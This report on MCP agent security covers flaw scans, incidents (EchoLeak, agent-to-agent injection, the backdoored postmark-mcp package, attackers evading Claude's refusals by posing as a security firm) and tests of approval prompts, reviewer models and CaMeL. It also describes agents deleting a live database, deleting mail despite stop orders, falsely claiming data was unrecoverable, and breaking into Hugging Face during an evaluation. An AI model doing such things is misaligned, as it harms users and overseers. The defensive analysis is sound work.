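In 40.6% of cases, at least one change was "silent", meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Many silent changes are probably harmless, such as a developer rewriting a clumsy description. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. If the bookkeeper had connected one of them, her assistant could have started sending the firm's data to another machine without her knowledge. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

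At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, so a careful review can be out of date within hours.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan's data wouldn't show it if a developer rewrote the descriptions that the model reads. That kind of change matters most for tool poisoning.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity flag, but this doesn't show that the changes introduced the flaws. Kraishan attributes the link to developers with loose working habits, who produce more of both.

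A server's code can also change when its developer does nothing. Most software uses packages written by other people, and a server that accepts any version of a package may receive new code the next time somebody installs the server. An attacker who takes over the package can then reach every server that depends on it, even those with no flaws in their own code. By Kraishan's corrected estimate, 2.75% of servers have this weakness, and his scanner detected it more accurately than any other weakness.

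### How common is tool poisoning?

Models often followed poisoned descriptions in the MCPTox experiment, but the researchers had planted those descriptions. Scans of real servers report different rates of poisoning. Hasan and colleagues report it in 5.5% of servers, Padilla flagged 47 of 414 (11%), and Kraishan found none among 14,353.

Kraishan found no malicious instructions in tool descriptions, but he could check only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories he searched because he recovered no tool definitions from the rest. Finding none in 4,238 would still be strong evidence if his search patterns were reliable, since the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 0.09%. However, the patterns detect only obvious wording, such as an order to hide something from the user, and could miss an instruction phrased as ordinary technical advice.

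The higher figures are also uncertain. Padilla's category includes servers that changed their tools between two requests without announcing it, and he hasn't measured how often his automated tests raise false alarms. TrendAI lists 185 cases of prompt injection among its 4,982 issues and labels them "malicious behavior", but text that can steer a model may also get into a server through carelessness.

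Obvious tool poisoning seems to be much rarer in the public registry than missing logins and other ordinary flaws. This is somewhat reassuring for a user who picks a server at random, but less so when the threat is a determined attacker, who needs only one widely installed server and has every reason to disguise his instructions.

### Abandoned and short-lived servers

Many published servers are of little use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covers 8,401 valid projects from six marketplaces and classes more than half of projects as abandoned or of low value. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports attempts to start 7,222 open-source servers locally, which succeeded for 86.3% of those written in Python but only 11.9% of those written in Rust. Some failures may have been due to a missing setting rather than broken code.

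In Kraishan's data, 15% of the servers that gave a GitHub address (2,548 of 17,190) pointed to code that was no longer there. Yet the typical repository he could examine had been updated only 16 days earlier. The registry evidently contains many dead entries alongside servers that developers are actively changing.

Of the 464 live servers that Padilla reached on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Some may have come back, because developers run test servers on laptops and temporary hosts. Only nine of the 41 servers that he rated as critical risks were unreachable. Padilla suggests that people rely on these 41 for real work, though that is a small sample.

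Attackers have less time to exploit a short-lived server, but repairs to it are also harder to confirm. The server may go offline before its developer receives a warning, then reappear at a new address with the same flaw. An abandoned server is worse for anyone who still uses it, because nobody is likely to fix the flaws researchers find.

### Why the published rates differ

These studies give very different answers to what sounds like the same question:

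| Study | What counts as a flaw | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One of three flaws, confirmed by an attack | At most 0.27% of 39,884 |
| Hasan and colleagues | A general vulnerability in the code | 7.2% |
| Kraishan | A high-severity pattern in the code | 11.1% of 14,353, or about 7.6% corrected |
| Padilla | A vulnerability confirmed by hand on a live server | At most 16% of 414 |
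| TrendAI | Any issue in an AI-assisted audit | 60% of 9,695, or 23% without those that only lack a login |
| *My Credentials, Please* | A potential vulnerability flagged in the code | 66% of 4,292, or 13% of 21,097 |

In the last row, the researchers flagged 2,818 servers, which is 66% of the 4,292 for which their analysis produced results but only 13% of the 21,097 in their catalogue. The 13% figure includes the servers they couldn't analyse, as if all of them were sound. The 66% figure covers only open-source servers that they could download and analyse, which may differ from the rest.

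TrendAI's two rates depend on whether a missing login counts as a flaw. It often should for a server on the open internet, but many public MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the protocol doesn't expect a login. A source-code scan that counts every missing login as a flaw will therefore include servers that strangers can't reach.

The scanner's accuracy can matter just as much. Without a manual check, Kraishan would have overstated command injection about sixfold. He argues that researchers can't compare rates from different scanners unless they know how often each one is right. The lower rates in the table are more likely to come from studies that required strong proof, so a low rate doesn't mean that the servers were safer.

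### A share of servers is not a share of use

All these percentages give an unknown hobby project the same weight as a server that thousands of companies use. Half of the servers in Kraishan's scan had at most one GitHub star, and a few popular servers accounted for most npm downloads in Stein's census.

Suppose there are 1,000 servers and 100 of them are flawed. Ten popular servers each handle 8% of all tool calls, and the other 990 split the remaining 20% equally. If none of the popular ten is flawed, only about 2% of calls go to a flawed server. If two of the ten are flawed, the share rises to about 18%. A scan would show that 10% of servers are flawed in both cases.

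Popular servers may be somewhat safer, but the evidence is mixed. Kraishan found high-severity flags on 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second-lowest tenth, with no steady trend in between. Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a high-severity flag were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to contain more code, and so more places for flaws. TrendAI found about the same number of issues per server at every level of popularity, and little difference between marketplace-verified and unverified servers.

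Even a flaw rate weighted by use would treat all tools alike, though a flaw in a server that can read the payroll matters more than the same flaw in one that reports the weather. Public scans also leave out the private servers that companies build for themselves, which may hold the most sensitive data.

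## Incidents in real use

A scan can find a faulty server, but it can't show whether anyone was harmed through it. The main evidence of harm is incident reports written by victims, security companies and AI developers. Some of the best-known incidents had no victims, because researchers found a weakness, showed that an attack worked and told the company concerned.

Even an alarming incident is poor evidence that tools add risk if a chat-only system could have caused the same harm.

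### EchoLeak, a demonstration

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's work email, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs showed that a stranger could extract private data from it by sending the user one email. *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the attack as a chain in which each step got past a different safeguard:

1. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions. The email read like a harmless business message, and the classifier let it through.
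2. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private material, then write a link whose address contained some of that material. Copilot was supposed to remove links from its answers, but the filter didn't recognize a less common way of writing them.
3. The user would still have had to click the link. The attackers avoided this by using an image, because browsers load images automatically.
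4. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but the approved list included a Microsoft domain used by Teams, and the researchers found a way to send the request through it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate if "real-world" means an attack on a real product, but the term doesn't imply that anyone lost data.

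Copilot needed no action tool for any of this. It searched and wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data out by requesting an image whose address contained the stolen text, the channel Willison warned about. A company that had removed every tool for sending mail or changing files would still have been exposed.

The added risk here came from a tool that could only read the mailbox. A chat-only system that displayed images the same way could have leaked whatever the user had pasted into the conversation, but it couldn't have searched the mailbox for more.

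### Instructions passed from agent to agent

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argues that companies overlook what happens when one agent hands work to another. His May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, describes attacks that enter through one protocol and exploit the trust between agents to reach something available only through a second protocol.

The following month, under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed, he described a typical attack sequence in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, titled *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). An agent first reads a hostile instruction. It then uses an MCP tool on an internal service and delegates a task to a second agent through A2A. The second agent trusts the request as much as it would trust the first agent, and may go on to deal with an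 outside company in the first agent's name.

Anyone can submit such a draft, and the standards body had not adopted this one. The draft also overstates its case in places. It claims that MCP's specification contains no binding security requirements, but the specification requires clients, for example, to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It cites MCPTox as evidence that attackers can exploit these weaknesses in production, but in that study Wang and colleagues planted the poisoned tools themselves.

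The evidence from real products came in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a flaw that Mohiuddin had reported. In every case the flaw was server-side request forgery, because the MCP server fetched agent-supplied addresses without checking where they led.

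Google's case is the best documented. Its public advisory on the MCP Toolbox for Databases rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10, lists the affected versions and credits Mohiuddin. The details of JPMorgan's case come from Mohiuddin, who says that a server for searching documentation had two tools for fetching content, one that checked addresses against an approved list and one that fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw wasn't in the code JPMorgan copied.

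Mohiuddin had predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would make this mistake. Finding it at five unrelated organizations is reasonable support for that. But Stanciuc's account omits how many servers he examined without finding the flaw, so it doesn't show how common the flaw is. The flaws also varied in severity. The Russian technology site iXBT reports one at another company, Rapid7, that was rated only 2.7 out of 10.

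These repairs confirm that a manipulated agent could have made a server connect somewhere it shouldn't, which is one step in an attack that spreads between agents. They don't show that a hostile instruction passed through several working agents at Google or JPMorgan and extracted anyone's data. None of these accounts identifies a victim, though Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

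A separate demonstration comes closer to the full chain. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* describes how researchers put instructions in a proposed code change on GitHub. A low-privilege agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit read the proposal and passed the instructions to a more privileged agent, which could then have approved code or interfered with the software build and release process. Google closed the reported attack routes before they became public.

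### Is it ordinary prompt injection?

iXBT cites Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. Earlier research supports his view. In 2023, before either MCP or A2A existed, Greshake and colleagues tested a hostile email designed to spread from one assistant to the next.

The new name still describes a problem that the older one leaves vague. In the example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent forwards a stranger's payment request to a finance agent, which might have ignored the same request if it had come straight from the stranger. The attack on the first agent is prompt injection, but the second agent's mistake is to treat the sender's identity as proof that the request is legitimate. A better filter on the inbox is only one way to prevent that mistake.

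So the dispute is mostly about novelty. Even if Vervier is right that Mohiuddin discovered no new kind of attack, companies could still have forgotten to defend against this one.

A chat-only system could pass an instruction along such a chain only if a person copied it from one window to the next. The forged requests, however, don't always need a language model. If a server with this flaw is open to the internet and requires no login, an attacker can send it a harmful address directly.

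### The postmark-mcp package

The clearest attack on actual users came from a malicious tool and involved no prompt injection. Companies use Postmark to send email such as receipts and password resets. In 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published an MCP server on npm called `postmark-mcp` that let an agent send email through a Postmark account. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

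The security company Koi published the original report after its software flagged the change. According to Koi, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's genuine project on GitHub, added the line and used the same name. He didn't answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. That prevented new downloads, but installed copies would have kept forwarding mail until their owners removed them.

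Postmark confirmed the backdoor, denied any part in it, and said it had not published its own MCP server on npm at the time. Nobody disputes the main facts, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which it treated as 300 organizations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Koi calls this a rough guess, but its headline claim of thousands of stolen emails is based on it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a little over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. If both figures are right, total downloads barely exceeded one week's worth at Koi's rate.

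Many of those downloads must also have been of earlier, harmless versions, or made by automated systems that copy everything on npm. If 300 downloads were of the bad version and 20% of those were in use, there would have been 60 installations, perhaps some at the same organization. At Koi's assumed 10 to 50 emails a day each, 600 to 3,000 emails would have been stolen daily. These numbers are no better founded than Koi's, but they show how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim or counted the emails.

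In this attack, the model called the tool with the right recipient and text, and the server added the hidden copy afterwards. If the bookkeeper at the printing firm had used this package, her assistant would have shown her an accurate draft, and she would have approved it. Human approval covers only the call that the model writes, so it would not have stopped the server from adding the copy.

A chat-only system couldn't have caused this loss, since it doesn't send mail. But the attack didn't need a language model. A dishonest developer could have put the same line in an ordinary software package for sending email, and any website that used the package would have leaked its messages. MCP contributed by making it normal for people to hand their mail to a server written by someone they had never heard of. Kraishan found that half of the servers with several versions had changed after publication,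 which makes the case look less unusual, even if most such changes are innocent.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. The agent could write code and run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

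Lemkin described the incident publicly as it happened, with screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep development work separate from live data. The agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded.

Nobody seriously disputes that the agent deleted the data, but why it did so is unclear. When Lemkin asked, it wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results, which many news reports repeated as a confession. But a model's later explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with what led to the command. The agent probably didn't misunderstand a request to delete something, because Lemkin's instructions contained no such request. In the terms used for the experiments on long tasks, it exceeded its instructions.

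A chatbot without tool access might have suggested a destructive command, and Lemkin, who isn't a professional programmer, might have pasted it in. But he would have had to run it himself on a live database during his own freeze. The false statement about recovery, however, could have come from any chat-only system. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could have restored in minutes, so the potentially permanent part of the damage depended on what the agent told him rather than on its access to tools.

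### A runaway inbox

A similar accident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. By her account, it began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite the orders to stop that she sent from her phone. She had to run to the computer to shut it down.

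Yue blamed the size of her inbox. She had tried the same arrangement on a small test inbox, where it worked well. With her real mail, she said, the conversation grew so long that the software replaced the earlier part with a summary, which left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, because a model can follow only the instructions in the text it receives, but it is her own diagnosis, and the evidence is her posts and screenshots. The technology site TechCrunch covered the story but said it couldn't verify what had happened. The deletions may not have been final, because mail services usually keep deleted messages for a while.

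The agent had permission to delete throughout. Yue had told it to get human approval first, but only in the conversation, so the instruction was lost when that part of the conversation was removed. If the host had held each deletion until she confirmed it, she would only have had to reject some unwanted prompts after the agent lost the instruction.

This harm did depend on tools. A chat-only system might have produced an equally bad list of messages to delete, but Yue would have deleted them herself and could have stopped after the first few. The accident also fits the narrower version of the argument about errors, that the danger comes from actions taking effect before a person can check them. The fault did not appear in her trial on the small inbox because it occurred only when the task became long.

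### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying operation in which the attackers used Claude to carry out most of the tasks. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said they succeeded in a small number of cases and took data, but it did not name the victims.

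The group built a system around Claude Code and attached tools to it through MCP. Most were ordinary, publicly available programs for testing network security. MCP let Claude start them, read their output and choose what to do next. To get around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, the attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

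Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It also reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outside researchers doubted parts of this account soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others complained that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces that defenders normally share after an intrusion, such as the addresses the attackers used. Without them, no outsider could look for the same attackers or confirm the story. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group questioned why models that frustrate everyone else with refusals would comply so readily with attackers. Anthropic also had to correct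 its claim that the system had made thousands of requests per second. In the correction, Anthropic said the system had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The percentage is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Suppose a group's software sends 900 routine probes while its members make 100 choices. The software has carried out 90% of the actions, but simple scripts could have done the same years ago. Anthropic says Claude also read unfamiliar systems' replies and decided what to try next, which a script can't do. The share of those judgements that Claude made would be a more useful figure than its share of all the work.

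A skilled group could probably have broken into the same organizations with a chat-only model, or with none. But its members would have had to run each program, copy the output into the chat and carry out the advice themselves, which is a great deal of labour for 30 targets. GTG-1002 is therefore evidence that tools can let capable attackers do more with fewer people, but not that beginners can now do the same. The sceptics about misuse largely accept the first claim.

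### Agents that went beyond their tests

Some incidents in 2026 involved neither an outside attacker nor a malicious user. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. In September, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had also probed US government websites. A chat-only model could not have reached any of these systems without a person to act for it. Because the agents were working on attacks in a developer's own test, the Hugging Face case is better evidence of how far capable agents may go in pursuit of a task than of the risks of an ordinary office assistant.

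### From cases to a rate

Judging how dangerous agents are from reported incidents requires knowing how many tasks agents carried out and what share of accidents becomes public. Nobody knows either number. Suppose the press reports ten serious accidents in a year in which agents complete a billion tasks. That is one reported accident per 100 million tasks, but if only one accident in 10,000 becomes public, the true rate is one per 10,000 tasks.

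That share also differs by type of harm. The owner of a missing database notices within minutes and has every reason to complain, while a hidden copy of an email causes no visible disruption. Lemkin and Yue both saw the damage as it happened, but the people using `postmark-mcp` learned of theirs from a security company. Case reports therefore probably overstate how common deletion is relative to silent theft.

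Companies decide much of what the public hears about incidents involving agents. A firm that loses customers' personal data may have a legal duty to report it, but a firm whose agent sends a supplier the wrong payment date has no such duty and would rather not publicize the mistake. Successes also go unreported. If an assistant notices that an invoice is fraudulent and the bookkeeper doesn't pay it, nobody writes an incident report, so readers can't tell from the public cases whether agents prevent more losses than they cause.

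Most people who report incidents have something to gain. Koi ends its article by recommending its own product, which blocks packages like the one described. Mohiuddin develops a scanner for MCP servers and coined the term he wants others to adopt. Anthropic used its report to advertise its vigilance and its model's abilities, although it also told customers that spies had used Claude successfully. Vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to describe flaws in their own products as minor and already fixed. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, a statement only Microsoft could check.

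A source with an interest in an incident can still report it accurately, and some claims deserve more trust because they are awkward for the source. Masad had no commercial reason to confirm that Replit's agent had deleted a customer's database, and Google acknowledged a serious flaw in its own software in its advisory. Estimates of scale deserve less trust. Koi could show the line of code that copied the emails, but it had to guess the number of emails.

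## Tests of safeguards

Human approval would probably have saved Summer Yue's mail, but not the emails that `postmark-mcp` copied. Different failures need different protections. A person can check each action, developers can train the model to resist hostile text, software can limit what a manipulated agent can reach, or a snapshot can make the damage reversible. Nearly all of these address manipulation and error. They do little about misuse, because a user who intends harm also approves the calls and chooses the settings. Developers still rely mainly on refusals and on watching accounts for suspicious activity to counter misuse.

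### Approval in MCP applications

MCP recommends but does not require human approval of tool calls, and most developers leave it out. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers, all from GitHub projects with at least ten stars. Only 37.2% had a step that holds a tool call until the user allows or denies it. In 77.2%, users could switch servers or tools on and off in advance, but this control does not check individual calls once a tool is on. A fifth had neither control. Most of these kept a log, which helps someone investigate a tool call afterwards but does not prevent it.

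The researchers used a language model to sort the applications, and its labels matched theirs about 98% of the time, so the percentages are probably close. But the percentages aren't weighted by use, so a hobby project counts as much as a popular assistant. Nearly a third of the projects were developer tools or infrastructure, where an approval prompt before every call may make little sense. Users may also turn off an approval step that is in the code.

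### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern routine commands, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that products shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

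To test how carefully people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. It replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it offers an automatic alternative to human approval.

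People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excess ones. This figure may understate how attentive they were, because some of the excess actions were arguably helpful. For example, nearly nine in ten of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

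Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved something questionable. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a session of ordinary ones. The experiments differ too much to show which factor mattered most, but the wording of the prompts is a plausible candidate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with file-handling agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

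Yan also had one group decide in advance, by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information). This group blocked only 97 of 245 excess actions, or 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Some members of this group joined later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but there was no sign that people made better decisions on the remaining prompts.

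Another approach is to ask for fewer, more specific approvals. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties each approval to the stated effects of a call, so approval of one effect can't be used for another. In a test, agents with this system completed all 97 ordinary tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated by software, so the test shows that agents can complete ordinary tasks under this design but doesn't show whether people would read the prompts.

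### A second model as reviewer

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether an action may run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because developers can usually restore an earlier version. The second model reviews everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools.

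The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't argue for its actions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

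Anthropic measured how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions and how often it blocks safe ones. Anthropic also paid the safety company Apollo Research to attack the system. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the only independent test that measured both rates, using deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
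|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft | 5.7% | Not measured |
| The 1,053 commands from the study of testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% | 20% |
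| Ji and colleagues, only actions that reached the reviewer | 70% | 32% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, asking Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

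Ji and colleagues built their test around this weakness. For example, they asked Claude to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket on a system where coworkers had jobs with similar names. Claude attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them through, including 51 file edits that never reached the reviewer. Auto mode might block the command that cancels a coworker's job but allow an edit that removes the same job from a list stored in the project.

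The 81% figure is too pessimistic for ordinary work. On a real system, editing a local file often wouldn't cancel anything. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested an earlier version, which Anthropic has since improved. But the reviewer missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it, so a vague request remains risky even when every action goes through review.

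The reviewer does well compared with a tired human. In the study of testers, it blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Someone who reads every prompt closely would presumably add more than 6, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

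Cursor, the company behind the code editor of that name, lets its reviewer open files, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The reviewer can therefore check what a script contains before the agent runs it, which Anthropic's reviewer can't do for a script that was already in the project. However, a hostile comment in a file it opens could influence Cursor's reviewer too.

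Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. At some corporate customers, earlier controls had blocked roughly 40% of actions. These figures measure convenience rather than safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would interrupt nobody. Gomes and McPeak do not report how often the reviewer missed dangerous actions or blocked safe ones.

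*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Claude Code partly addresses this by letting companies tell the reviewer which systems to trust and add actions it must never allow. Ordinary users are unlikely to write such rules, and Yan's experiment gives little reason to think the rules would help them much.

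### Training and filters against injection

Reviewing actions catches an attack only after the model has followed the hostile text. Developers also train models to ignore instructions in tool output, and some add a filter that scans the output before the model reads it. In auto mode, a filter adds a warning to what Claude reads if it finds signs of prompt injection.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both layers by trying each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent with a similar automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

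Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. Adding the reviewer cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, but it could stop few additional attacks on Claude because Claude's training had already made almost all of them fail.

Zero successes in 720 attempts don't mean zero risk. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% could produce that result, and ten tries at the same scenario aren't independent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test shows how well the newer models resist attacks developed against that one. An attacker can buy access to the current model and tune attacks on it directly.

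Defences have often failed when attackers could adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers didn't test auto mode, so the result doesn't carry over to it. But it does mean that a defence's score against fixed attacks is a poor guide to how well it will hold up once attackers know the defence.

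Apollo's work for Anthropic was closer to a real contest. Apollo attacked the reviewer, Anthropic improved it, and Apollo tested the new version with attacks it had kept secret. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Developers can keep improving filters and training in this way for as long as they keep testing, without ever making attacks impossible.

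### Separating the plan from the data

A more radical design accepts that a model may obey hostile text, and makes sure that the model reading such text can't choose what happens next. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but nothing from outside. It writes a short program that states which tools to call and in what order.
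2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. If the program needs a fact from an email or a web page, the interpreter gives the text to another model that has no tools. That model can only return a value, such as an invoice number.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that somebody wrote in advance. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

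For the bookkeeper's request, the planning model might write something like this:

```python
mails = search_inbox(sender="Harrow Paper")
number = extract(mails, "Which invoice is this about?")
invoice = find_invoices(supplier="Harrow Paper", number=number)
send_email(to=invoice.supplier_email,
           body="Payment is due to go out on " + invoice.payment_date)
```

A stranger emails a firm asking for a list of everything it owes. The model that reads the email has no tools, and the program has no step for fetching such a list, so the request fails however persuasive it is. The program sends its reply to the address in the firm's own accounts. If it had taken the address from the email instead, the address would have been labeled as coming from an outsider, and a rule could have held the message for the bookkeeper.

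The stranger can still lie, which might lead the reading model to return the wrong invoice number. Harrow Paper would then receive the payment date for a different invoice. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the flow of data, but it can't verify statements in an email or correct errors the planning model makes in interpreting the user's request.

In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The loss is mainly on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If the bookkeeper says "do whatever Harrow Paper's email asks", the planning model can't write a program because it has no access to the email. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the interpreter keeps sending permission requests and approval fatigue returns.

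Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way, because each click depends on what the last one brought up. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every branch it might need before it received any screenshot. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker who could change what was on the screen could still steer an agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

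### The Rule of Two

Few companies will rebuild their agents around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a designer can apply on paper. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

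An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers any change the agent makes, not only data theft.

The bookkeeper's assistant has all three properties, so the firm has to give something up:

| Design | What becomes of the stranger's email | What the bookkeeper loses |
|---|---|---|
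| CaMeL | The assistant reads it, but it can't add a tool call | Tasks in which an email decides the steps |
| Rule of Two, without outside input: only mail from verified, trusted addresses | The assistant never reads it | Help with a new supplier's message |
| Rule of Two, without private data: no accounts and no other mail | The assistant has nothing to leak | The payment date, which she must look up herself |
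| Rule of Two, without action: drafts only | A leak needs her to send the draft | Replies while she is away |

The second design works only if the suppliers' accounts are secure. If a thief takes over Harrow Paper's mailbox, his message arrives from a trusted address. The last design is the cheapest for this firm, but it leaves the bookkeeper as the only check.

The rule also addresses only manipulation, and the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database did so without hostile input. The rule doesn't prevent all manipulation either. An agent that reads outside text and can act, but has no access to private data, satisfies the rule and could still be tricked into deleting public files.

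### Limits on authority

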